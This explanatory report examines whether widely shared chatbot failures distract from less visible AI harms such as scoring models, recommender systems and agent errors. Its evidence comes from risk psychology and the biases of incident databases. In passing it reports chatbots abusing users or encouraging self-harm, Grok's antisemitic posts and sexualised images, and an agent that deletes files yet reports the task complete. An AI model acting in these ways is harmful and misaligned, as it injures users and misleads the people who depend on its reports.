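# Do quotable chatbot failures draw attention away from less visible AI failures?

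## What does it mean to say that chatbot transcripts distort concern about AI?

Outsiders notice some AI failures far more easily than others. If a chatbot insults or threatens someone, that person can post a screenshot, and anyone who reads it will understand what went wrong. Failures in a scoring model are harder to notice. Such a model gives each person a number, such as an estimated chance of repaying a loan, and a bank or public office uses the number to accept or refuse them. When the model scores people too low, each of them gets an ordinary refusal that contains nothing worth quoting, and they can't see one another's refusals.

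Something similar happened in Arkansas, where the state used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities would get under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Many recipients lost hours although their health had not changed. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of people in the programme. Recipients complained, but neither the agency nor the vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

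Some researchers argue that public debate, policy and even AI safety research give too much attention to failures that can be shown in a screenshot and too little to failures like the one in Arkansas. Their argument combines several claims, and each needs different evidence.

### Terms

Conversational harm is harm that comes about through what a chatbot says to a user, for example when it encourages self-harm, abuses the user or states falsehoods. A quotable output is a short piece of chatbot text, or a screenshot, that people can repeat and understand without further context. The two often coincide but need not. An absurd answer may spread widely and hurt nobody, while a chatbot on which a child slowly becomes dependent may do serious harm without producing one line that a newspaper would print. As *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) notes of 1,331 AI incidents involving children,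 slow harms such as dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a separate event that anyone could report. (An AI incident is an event in which, according to a public database, an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did.)

A low-visibility failure is an AI failure that produces no memorable text, image or single event by which an outsider would recognise it. Four kinds recur in the debate:

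- Errors of AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as running code or filling in forms. An agent that slightly misreads an instruction may overwrite data or change who has access to a file.
- Effects of recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees. Hoffmann cites an audit of Amazon in which users who had interacted with products promoting vaccine misinformation became more likely to find misinformation on their homepage.
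- Correlated failures, in which many automated decisions go wrong in the same way because they share a model, data or a supplier. One applicant may receive rejection after rejection because all the employers bought their screening software from the same vendor.
- Structural risks, which arise from how AI changes incentives, institutions or the balance of power, without any single system malfunctioning. If only a few companies can afford to work on the largest models, those companies can come to set the research agenda for everyone else.

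AI failures vary in how visible they are, and a failure's visibility can change. US courts used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, and in any single case a wrong score looked like any other. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of more than 18,000 people and found that the program wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. It took this statistical analysis to make COMPAS one of the most famous cases of algorithmic bias.

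### The best-known chatbot episodes

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter. It soon posted inflammatory and offensive tweets, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. The company blamed the tweets on users who had set out to provoke Tay.

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chat mode to its Bing search engine. Users published conversations in which the chatbot, code-named "Sydney", turned hostile or said it loved them.

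The lawsuits over teenagers' suicides began on 22 October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion app Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. Her case and several others ended in settlements. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026.

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, at one point under the name "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, blamed an update that had made the chatbot susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones.

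A second Grok scandal may belong on the list. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, people discovered in January 2026 that Grok would turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, says that Grok generated, and X carried, at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

The episode fits only in part. Each image, like a screenshot, showed outsiders plainly what had gone wrong. But the harm was not conversational, because it came from the pictures and fell on the people in the photographs rather than coming from anything the chatbot said to its user. There were also too many images for this to be a good example of outrage over something trivial. It is better to treat the episode as a related case, which shows that an AI failure can be conspicuous without being quotable.

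### Three claims in one

The claim about *skew* is that quotable outputs get attention out of proportion to the harm behind them. It concerns salience, which is how readily something draws attention and comes to mind, regardless of its size or importance. Testing for skew requires measuring a type of failure's share of attention, for example in news stories or research papers, and its share of the harm. The share of harm depends on exposure, which is the number of people, conversations or decisions in which the harm could have occurred.

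Harm is much harder to measure than coverage, and counts of AI incidents are a poor substitute. Incident databases depend on journalists, and Hoffmann warns that they therefore contain too many events that grab attention or touch on current debates. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) similarly describes databases as likely to record acute, dramatic harm to vocal individuals and unlikely to record slow, diffuse harm. A chart in which chatbots account for most incidents could therefore reflect what reporters find interesting. A type of failure with large measured harm and little coverage would be better evidence of skew. The claim of distortion would be weaker if conversational harms turned out to be common enough to match the coverage they get. This is quite possible for products with very large numbers of users, since even a rare harm then reaches many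 people.

The claim about *steering* is that attention changes what the public worries about and what governments do. Polls that shift after an episode would support it, as would legislators who name the episode and write a rule that fits it closely. The claim would be weaker if opinion did not shift or if the rule was drafted before the episode. A rule passed soon after an episode is weak evidence by itself, because a politician may use a scandal to pass a measure they already wanted. Skew can also occur without steering, because the press can be preoccupied with chatbots while officials work on something else.

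The strongest claim is *diversion*, which means that attention to chatbots reduces the concern, money or political time that other AI risks receive. Coverage can be skewed without diversion. Suppose that newspapers run 10 stories a month about chatbots and 10 about AI agents. The month after a chatbot scandal, they run 40 about chatbots and 15 about agents. The agents' share of the coverage has dropped from half to 27%, so if agents do as much harm as chatbots, coverage is now badly skewed. Yet readers are seeing more about agents than before, and the extra chatbot stories may have replaced sport or celebrity news.

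It may also have come partly from agents, even though their coverage rose. If a security failure that month would otherwise have earned agents 20 stories, the scandal reduced their coverage by five. Diversion means that a topic gets less attention than it would otherwise have received, so a rise or fall in coverage isn't enough to show whether it happened. Researchers can get closer to an answer by showing a chatbot scandal to one randomly chosen group and an unrelated story to another, then asking both groups how much they worry about agents or scoring models. Outside the laboratory, diversion is most plausible where resources are fixed, such as a parliamentary committee's hearing days or a safety team's staff. Whether a person's capacity for worry has a similar limit is an empirical question.

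Attention to chatbots can also draw attention to other AI failures. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, which had begun rolling out a system of autonomous agents in ChatGPT two weeks before. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the complaints focus mostly on risks to children and on physical harm (suicide, violence, delusions, dangerous medical advice). But they also raise concerns about "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against the user's intention, and Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Lawsuits mainly about conversational harm thus also addressed agents' errors. This evidence is only suggestive, because OpenAI had recently made admissions about an agent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the states might have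 acted on those admissions anyway.

### Who holds the thesis, and in what form

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), both at the Technical University of Munich, make the most general claim in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, that discourse on AI safety "still focuses disproportionately on visible failures". The failures they consider neglected have four features. They look like ordinary operation, so people get used to them. They spread across models, tools, staff and institutions, with no single bad answer to point to. They build up over time. They also weaken the checks that would have caught them, as when an organisation keeps a human reviewer but gives that person too little time or authority to question the machine.

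The claim is that attention is skewed towards visible failures, and it concerns people who work on AI safety more than the general public. Kasneci and Kasneci do not claim that visible failures divert attention from hidden ones, and they call existing work on misuse and catastrophic risk essential. They count "hypothetical catastrophic scenarios" among the visible failures, even though these have not happened and have left no transcript. Someone who fears that chatbot scandals distract from the danger of an AI catastrophe would therefore find that danger among the failures that Kasneci and Kasneci think already get too much attention. The article is a perspective piece and gives no estimate of how common the hidden failures are. "Disproportionately" is the judgement of two informed researchers, and testing it would require measurements from other sources.

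In *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) distinguish generative AI, which produces text or images, from predictive AI, which forecasts what will happen to a person, or what that person will do, so that an institution can make a decision about them. They argue that predictive AI often does not work at all. In one of their cases, a program estimated that an 85-year-old patient would be ready to leave care after 17 days. After those 17 days she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but her insurance payments stopped. In Princeton University's *‘AI Snake Oil’*, an interview from about two years after ChatGPT appeared, Narayanan says that policymakers are mainly concerned with generative AI, while predictive AI is "invisibly making massively consequential decisions about people's lives". He borrows the security expert Bruce Schneier's rule of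 thumb that a risk in the news is not one to worry about.

Narayanan claims skew and, because he is talking about policymakers, something close to steering. He and Kapoor give concrete cases of harm, but his claim about attention rests on his experience of the field and describes the situation around 2024. Their division between predictive and generative AI also fits the contrast between low-visibility and quotable failures only loosely. COMPAS is predictive AI but famous, and agents built on generative models can now make mistakes that no user ever reads.

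Drawing on a review of more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection, Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly with model capabilities". She criticises policy that treats the computing power behind a model as a sign of how dangerous it is, and cites harms from modest, single-purpose systems, including the Arkansas algorithm and a Starbucks scheduling program that gave workers shifts that changed at short notice. Her evidence doesn't measure attention to chatbots, but it does undercut one possible defence of that attention, that chatbots deserve the most scrutiny because they run on the most capable models.

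The finding is based on a reading of cases, not a calculated correlation, and the cases come from a database that Hoffmann acknowledges is biased towards newsworthy incidents. Her counts also don't show which systems do the most damage. She attributes 89 incidents in a random sample of 200 to AI failures, but that category includes both biased risk scores and chatbots that threatened users.

### Biased compared with what?

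Attention is biased if it departs from the correct allocation, but people disagree about what that allocation is. The most obvious standard is harm already done, but even that requires a common unit for comparing one teenager's death with the loss of care hours by many disabled people. A standard of expected harm would multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability. This would give more weight to events that have never occurred and make the answer depend on contested forecasts.

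One could also hold that attention should go where it would change the most. A quotable failure can then merit more coverage than its share of the harm, because the company responsible can often correct it quickly once the public complains, while a month of headlines may have little effect on a slow shift of power between institutions. Blame can matter too, since someone who thinks a company commits a grave wrong when its product encourages a child to die will not accept that the number of victims alone determines how much attention the case deserves. Two people could therefore agree on all the figures for news coverage and harm and still disagree about whether the coverage was biased.

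## Why would a chatbot's words be remembered when other failures are not?

People can agree that chatbot scandals are easy to remember even if they disagree about how much attention the scandals deserve. The argument that these scandals skew attention usually also relies on a claim from psychology, that people mistake what they remember easily for what is common. On this view, someone who remembers a chatbot's threats but has never heard of a faulty scoring model would think that chatbots fail more often. Psychologists have studied this tendency for more than 50 years, mainly using word lists and causes of death, and some of their findings have held up much better than others.

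### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) explored it in ten experiments in *Availability*. One of their examples is a person estimating the local divorce rate by thinking of divorced acquaintances. The heuristic often works, because people generally recall common things more easily than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

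In one experiment, participants listened to a recorded list of 39 names, with either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Those asked to write down the names remembered, on average, 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. A separate group of 99 people judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. The recording did not repeat the famous names more often than the others, so their fame was enough to make them seem more numerous.

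In another experiment, on how people search their memories, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first for most of them. It is easier to think of words that begin with K than words with K as the third letter. In a variant of the experiment, paying people for accurate answers made no difference.

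AI failures may pose a similar problem. Shocking things a chatbot said are easy to recall, but decisions that went wrong because of a model are hard to recall, since few people who receive such a decision know that a model was involved. This is an analogy, though. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments tested only how people estimate numbers, not whether they worry, and a person can believe that chatbots often insult their users without minding very much.

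### Do people misjudge deaths in the way that newspapers misreport them?

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) studied real dangers instead of word lists. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, to compare 41 causes of death, from botulism to heart disease, in pairs. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents together, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members said strokes killed more. On average, the students judged accidents to be 25 times as deadly as strokes.

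Another 74 students estimated how many people died of each cause in a year. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, whether or not the deaths were dramatic. If people judge AI in the same way, they will exaggerate any rare harm, quotable or not. Lichtenstein and colleagues then allowed for this general pattern to isolate other influences. Estimates for floods, tornadoes and accidents were still too high, and those for diabetes, asthma and heart disease were still too low. Drama did not explain every error, since the students also underestimated deaths from lightning.

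The researchers told 30 students that publicity and memorable cases distort such judgements and asked them to resist the effect, but these students did no better than the others. A journalist or AI researcher who has read about the availability heuristic may therefore be as prone to it as anyone else.

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that newspapers were partly to blame, so they went through 184 issues of the local daily in Eugene, Oregon. Homicide was 23% less frequent than suicide, but the paper reported it 9.6 times as often and gave it 15 times as much space. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) summarises a similar count that Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic published in 1979, covering two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides did, yet the newspapers ran about three times as many articles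 about homicides as about diseases.

Combs and Slovic then compared the number of deaths the newspapers reported from each cause with the number people believed had occurred. The correlation was about 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match. A common cause of death should produce both more reports and higher estimates, which could explain part of this correlation. But when Combs and Slovic held the real death rates constant, the correlations were even higher, at 0.89 for one paper and 0.85 for the other.

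This shows that the errors in people's estimates resembled the distortions in the papers, but not that the papers caused the errors. As Slovic and colleagues point out, editors may also print more about whatever the public already considers important. Or a tornado's drama could independently attract reporters and stick in people's minds. The correlation also involves no comparison between people who read the papers and people who don't. The same limits would apply to a finding that newspapers write a lot about chatbots and the public worries a lot about them.

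Later researchers have confirmed the distortion in the news. Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death* describes an analysis by the researcher Isch of 823,406 articles published by major US outlets between 1999 and 2020. Isch found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism, so terrorism received more than 11,000 times as much coverage per death. This is not necessarily a failing of the press, whose job is to report what is new. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from* states that its own comparison is not an argument for matching coverage exactly to deaths.

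The evidence that drama distorts people's estimates of risk has held up less well than the evidence that it distorts media coverage. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, looked for studies that had repeated both halves of the original work and found two, one from Germany and one from Switzerland. In all three datasets, the media gave dramatic deaths too much coverage for their frequency. But people overestimated dramatic deaths and underestimated undramatic ones only in the American data from the 1970s. Pachur calculated that the combined results were about seven times as likely if drama had no effect on people's errors as if it had one.

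Instead, the best predictor of people's estimates was the number of cases they could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances. This still fits the general idea of availability, since people relied on examples that came to mind. But they seem to have given less weight to examples they knew only from the media.

Pachur's conclusion has limits. The three studies had between 45 and 85 participants each, and the analysis compares only the order in which people ranked the causes of death, so it could miss smaller distortions. The conclusion also concerns beliefs about how often each cause occurs. Pachur accepts that news coverage may still affect how concerned people are, and describes the evidence on perceived risk as mixed. One group of researchers found that Americans and Hungarians viewed various risks differently, in ways that matched the news in each country. Another group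 followed a population over time and found no link between changes in coverage and changes in perceived risk.

If people judge AI as they judged deaths in the newer studies, a chatbot scandal may have little effect on how common they think such failures are. Many people use chatbots or know someone who does, and those ordinary conversations can correct the impression a scandal gives. Personal experience helps less with low-visibility failures. When someone's friend is refused a loan, the two of them may not know that a scoring model produced the refusal, so they learn nothing about such models from it.

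### Failures that nobody misses

Slovic and colleagues also describe an experiment on what people overlook, which may matter more here than the usual argument about examples that people remember too well. Students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was the cause. Some saw the full diagram, which listed six types of problem, such as a flat battery or a faulty ignition, plus a category for everything else. Others saw a version with only three of the six types.

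Anyone who noticed the omissions should have moved the missing problems into "everything else". In one version, that category's share should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it only doubled, and the students blamed the problems they could see for most of the rest. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly.

The experiment suggests how less visible failures could drop out of a debate without anyone deciding to ignore them. Suppose an official asks colleagues to divide 100 points of concern between chatbots that encourage self-harm, chatbots that state falsehoods and "other AI problems". Ranking systems, agents and scoring models would probably get fewer points than if the official had listed them separately. The mechanics' results give little reason to expect specialists to do much better. This too is an inference from a different subject, but researchers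 could easily test it by giving people longer and shorter lists of AI risks.

### Vivid words and named victims

People often use two other ideas from psychology to explain why a single story influences us more than a statistic. Both seem to fit chatbot transcripts well, but the evidence for each is weak.

The "vividness effect" is the supposed tendency of concrete, emotional information to persuade people more than a dry account of the same facts. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and found little support for it. In *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, Kisielius and Sternthal (1986) also noted that vividness often had no effect on people's attitudes, and that when it did, it could make them either more or less favourable.

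Some experiments find that people remember vivid material better, so it is reasonable to think that Sydney's declarations of love stuck in people's memories. It is less reasonable to assume that they changed anyone's opinion of AI, since some readers may have found the messages frightening and others merely funny. Vividness could also make people on social media stop and read a post when they scroll past most others. Laboratory studies could miss this effect because their participants usually read whatever the researcher gives them.

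The identifiable-victim effect is the tendency to give more help to one particular person than to a larger group described by a statistic. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, studied it through charitable donations. They argue that people decide by feeling and feel more sympathy for a single identified victim, so these victims are likely to receive too large a share of the available help. Many later studies also reported the effect.

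Maier and colleagues tried to repeat the 2007 research in 2024 and did not find the effect, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Their estimate of the effect was zero to three decimal places. Even at the upper end of the margin of error, identifying the victim would have accounted for only 0.3% of the variation between participants. This failed replication removes much of the support for one of the best-known studies of identified victims, though it does not refute every such study.

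Donating to a victim is also different from worrying about a technology, so psychological research on the power of a single victim doesn't establish that the deaths of named teenagers raised public fear of chatbots. A named person may matter for more practical reasons. Megan Garcia could sue over her son's death and speak to reporters about it, which nobody can do for a victim known only through statistics.

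### How repetition makes a claim more credible

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a belief can spread as people react to one another. In an availability cascade, someone expresses a belief, others repeat it, and the repetition makes it seem more plausible to the next person, who repeats it in turn.

People join in for two reasons. One is informational, since a person with little knowledge of a subject may sensibly treat other people's apparent beliefs as evidence. The other is reputational, because people may repeat a belief, or keep their doubts to themselves, in order to stay in good standing with those around them. For a chatbot transcript the process would go as follows:

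1. A user posts a hostile reply from a chatbot. Bing's users did exactly this in 2023, so at this step nobody has to reason from other hazards.
2. Readers remember the post, and it comes to mind when they next wonder how often chatbots become hostile. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments support this step, but they used names and letters, and Pachur's results suggest that people may discount an example they know only from the media.
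3. Readers share the post. Someone who sees 50 people complain about the chatbot takes this as a sign that the problem is widespread, even though all 50 are looking at the same screenshot. This is Kuran and Sunstein's informational motive. They wrote about risks from production, consumption and the environment, so its application to chatbots is an inference.
4. Doubters stay silent. A person who thinks that one conversation proves little may not want to appear to be defending a large company. The reputational motive is likewise an inference here, and a harder one to check, because silence leaves no record.
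5. The number of complaints becomes news in itself, and politicians and campaigners respond to it. The response gives people another reason to talk about the transcript, and the process starts again from a larger audience.

Many people may talk about a transcript without a cascade, because each had a bad experience with the chatbot or read the transcript and reached the same conclusion independently. To tell the difference, researchers could show the same transcript to several groups, vary only the number of people who appear to have shared it, and ask each group how common the problem is. A cascade requires the estimates to rise with the number of shares. Asking for opinions both in public and in private would help reveal the reputational motive.

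Cascades can also spread accurate beliefs. Campaigners can start one deliberately, and Kuran and Sunstein say that such campaigns sometimes benefit society and sometimes harm it. A transcript that spreads because people copy one another may still warn parents of a real danger. As safeguards, Kuran and Sunstein propose shielding civil servants from sudden public demands and giving everyone easy access to a scientific database of risks. AI incident collections are the obvious candidates for such a database, but they draw on the news and so may repeat journalists' choices about what to cover.

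A cascade can also begin without anything to quote. A quotable output may make one easier to start, but so can a sufficiently frightening story. Slovic and colleagues recall the debate over recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. Leading scientists in the field publicly raised the remote possibility that newly created organisms could escape and cause contamination. At first they won praise for their sense of responsibility. Then speculation grew, the most frightening scenarios got the widest publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

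### Five properties of a transcript

The psychology of memory only partly explains why transcripts spread. Much of the explanation may lie in the form of the evidence. A transcript can largely be understood on its own, is easy to share, and takes no expertise to judge. It has an identifiable speaker and often an identifiable victim, and a journalist can try to reproduce it by asking the chatbot the same question. The table compares transcripts with the evidence that three other failures typically leave, though every entry has exceptions.

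| | Chatbot transcript | Server log of an agent's error | Change to a ranking system | Rejected loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Complete in itself** | Mostly: it contains the question and the answer | No: readers need to know the task and the system | No: the change shows only when someone compares many feeds | No: the letter does not show how similar applicants fared |
| **Costs nothing to share** | Yes | Rarely: the company holds the log, which may contain private data | In part: users can share their own feeds but not the change | Yes, though the applicant must reveal private finances |
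| **Needs no expertise to judge** | Yes for a threat, less so for medical advice | No | No | No: anyone can understand a refusal, but not tell whether it was wrong |
| **Names a speaker or victim** | Speaker always, victim often | Seldom | Neither | Victim, and the lender as a kind of speaker |
| **A journalist can reproduce it** | Often | Only with access to the system | Only with test accounts or company data | Only with many comparable applications |

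Transcripts are not quite as good as they look in the first column. A screenshot may leave out earlier messages in which the user provoked the chatbot, as Microsoft said users had done with Tay. A journalist may be unable to reproduce the exchange, because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time and the company may have changed the system since. A transcript can also prove that a chatbot said something terrible without proving that the words hurt anybody. But readers who see a short, apparently complete exchange have little reason to ask what is missing, as with the diagrams of the car.

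The last column helps separate the properties. A rejected applicant is an identifiable victim and can tell a newspaper a sad story. So could the people in Arkansas who lost hours of home care, but until the lawsuit they could not show that the software was at fault. Such cases lack evidence that anything went wrong, even when the victim is sympathetic. This agrees with the weak results on identifiable victims and suggests that a transcript's advantage comes more from being complete and easy to check than from involving a named person.

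An agent's error can become quotable by accident. Many agents describe their work in ordinary English, so an agent that deletes a customer's files may also write a sentence admitting it. The customer can post that sentence as easily as any chatbot reply. If the agent instead reports that the task is complete, the customer has no admission to post, although the loss is just as great.

Somebody usually has to make the other failures quotable. ProPublica did this for COMPAS by turning thousands of unremarkable scores into one sentence about racial bias. That sentence was as easy to repeat as a chatbot's insult, but producing it required court records, statistical skill and a news organisation willing to pay for both.

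## Which AI failures reach the news and the incident databases?

Most faulty systems never attract an investigation like ProPublica's. Incident databases are the nearest thing to a public record of these systems' failures. The main databases draw on the news, so anyone who uses them to study whether chatbots get too much attention is looking at harms that other people have already selected.

### Six filters between a harm and a database

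In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through to be counted in a database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

People can detect an AI failure only if its harm is noticeable. The target of a chatbot's threat notices it at once, but someone whose credit score comes out too low may notice only a slightly higher interest rate.

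A harm must be attributed to AI before it is reported as an AI failure. People make this connection almost automatically with chatbot replies, because the replies appear in the chatbot's own window. They recognised the home-care cuts in Arkansas as an AI failure only after a lawsuit.

For a failure to reach the news or a database, someone also has to record it, and the record has to survive. Chatbot users make a record when they take a screenshot. With other systems, whether a record exists can depend on how people react to the error. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, after which armed police handcuffed the student. If a guard had looked at the image and let the student walk on, probably only the detector's log would have shown the mistake.

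An AI failure is disclosed only if the record of it reaches someone who will report it. Users hold their own chatbot transcripts, but the records of a scoring model or an agent usually sit with a company that has good reasons to keep quiet. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) searched 9,821 annual reports by companies listed in London for past harms from AI. An automated search marked passages in only seven reports, and when the researchers read these passages, only four of the reports described an incident that AI had caused. Yet 57.8% of the 2025 reports from companies on the main market mentioned AI as a risk. Companies are unlikely to admit to incidents in an annual report, though, so these figures are weak evidence of how many occurred.

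Incident-reporting laws do not fill this gap. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but authorities need not publish the reports. Laws in California and, from 2027, New York don't require public disclosure either, and they cover only a handful of leading developers and only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control.

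A company has less choice about acknowledging a failure that happened in public. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 163 reports that editors of the AI Incident Database had tagged as responses, a label meant for official statements by the companies responsible. About 97% did not fit that definition. The genuine statements it describes concerned failures that the companies could hardly deny: Microsoft's Tay, historically inaccurate pictures from Google's Gemini chatbot, and a security robot that ran into a toddler in a shopping centre.

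After someone publishes a report of an AI failure, the case must still pass two filters to enter an incident database. The database has to pick up the report (capture), and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

According to Mengesha and colleagues, harms have a high chance of being reported if they are sudden, dramatic, unmistakably due to AI, and affect English-speaking consumers. Their example is a chatbot in the United States that produces a shocking output, which goes viral and leads the company to issue a public statement. The chance is moderate for algorithmic bias that ends up in court and for incidents revealed by academic surveys. It is low for a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model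 without anyone having identified the problem.

This fits the thesis that quotable failures get more attention, but a second example of high inclusion, a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates, fits it less well. A crash leaves nothing to quote, but as with the viral chatbot, the harm is sudden and nobody doubts which machine was involved. The three levels are also the researchers' judgement, not measured rates, because measuring them would require knowing about the harms that nobody recorded.

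### A worked example with invented numbers

The filters matter so much because their effects multiply. Suppose that in one year chatbots abuse their users 10,000 times and scoring models wrongly reject 10,000 applicants. The figures in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Filter | Share of chatbot abuse that passes | Cases left | Share of wrong rejections that passes | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
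| **Before any filter** | | 10,000 | | 10,000 |
| **Detection** | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| **Attribution** | 0.9 | 4,500 | 0.3 | 600 |
| **Recording** | 0.9 | 4,050 | 0.5 | 300 |
| **Disclosure** | 0.5 | 2,025 | 0.2 | 60 |
| **Capture** | 0.5 | about 1,010 | 0.5 | 30 |
| **Scope** | 1.0 | about 1,010 | 0.5 | 15 |

The database would contain 67 times as many cases of chatbot abuse as of wrong rejections, although the two were equally common. Several filters together produce this gap, since even the most uneven one, attribution, lets chatbot abuse through only three times as easily. The database's staff need not favour chatbots, because both harms have the same chance of capture once they reach the staff.

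The example also shows why a rising count can mislead. If journalists began asking lenders whether a model was behind their refusals, the share that passes attribution might double to 0.6. The database would then record 30 wrong rejections instead of 15, and a reader of the chart could conclude that scoring models had become twice as harmful.

Researchers could correct for these filters if they knew the pass rates, but nobody has measured them for AI. With other invented figures, the gap could be fivefold or five-hundredfold. The filters also may not be independent. An investigation like ProPublica's can get thousands of errors detected, attributed and disclosed at once, and the database may then record them as a single case. The funnel is a good reason to distrust comparisons of raw counts, but researchers can't use it to estimate how large the distortion is.

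### How the two main databases find their cases

The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues described it in 2026, each of which gathers the available reports about one event. The database relies on volunteers. Most contributors submit articles they come across in their ordinary reading, while some set up keyword alerts or search for cases. Human editors then decide whether each article describes a new incident, belongs to an existing one or falls outside the definition of an incident.

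The other large collection is automated. It belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, and contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards at the same point. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to harm but did not. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, cases get in as follows:

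1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event".
2. The monitor retrieves the events that Event Registry has linked to concepts such as artificial intelligence, self-driving cars or facial recognition.
3. A small language model reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model then labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither.
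4. The models also classify the individual articles. If most of an event's articles get a different label from the event itself, the event takes the articles' label.
5. Another model compares each new case with the most similar ones already in the monitor and decides whether they belong together.

The second step builds the attribution filter into the software. If a newspaper blames a benefits office's mistake on "a computer error", Event Registry may not link the story to AI, in which case no model will assess it. A story about a chatbot is very unlikely to be missed this way.

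Both databases are also limited by their sources. Richards and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database's reports are almost all in English. In an interview for *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), the database's editor, Daniel Atherton, attributes part of the recent rise in incidents to closer media scrutiny of AI.

### Harm without a date

The scope filter excludes many harms because they have no specific date. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) describe this as a limitation of their own data in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, which draws on the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection of AI controversies. Both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be "sudden". These definitions exclude gradual harms, such as the loss of critical thinking among people who leave their reasoning to chatbots and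 the devaluation of artists' work. Li and colleagues chose not to treat individual copyright disputes as signs of that devaluation because they considered this speculative.

This exclusion also affects conversational harm, since a child's growing dependence on a chatbot usually enters a database only if it ends in an event with a date, such as a death or a lawsuit. Still, 79 of the incidents involving children in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* concerned addiction or compulsive use, more than any other type of psychological harm. The study counted lawsuits, regulators' actions and journalistic investigations as incidents, which can give a date to a problem that built up over years. Sexualised depictions of children, which are easier to date, accounted for 316 cases.

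The OECD's definition is wider and explicitly allows for a "series of events", but in practice its monitor still depends on news about particular events. It does record some slow harms through articles about general patterns, such as a feature on how chatbots respond to distressed users. However, it lists a pattern that may affect thousands of people in the same way as a single mishap. Researchers who want a clean count of incidents usually remove such articles, which also removes much of the monitor's information about harm that accumulates.

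### Duplicates and busy volunteers

The OECD's monitor is also likely to count long-running stories more than once. It adds articles to an event for four days, and a later article is likely to become a separate incident. This matters little for a story that disappears after a weekend. But a lawsuit over a teenager's death makes news when the family files it, when the company responds and when the two sides settle, and each round of coverage may be counted as another incident. Duplication therefore inflates the count of the kind of story for which chatbots have become known.

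In a case study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD's monitor. Only three cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns. The same correction reduced the entries for 2024 from eight to one, so the raw entries greatly exaggerated both the number of cases and their growth.

The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates because editors merge reports about the same event, but it depends on a small number of people. Just 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions it had received. Richards and colleagues found that a handful had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted only one. The most active contributors were current or former editors.

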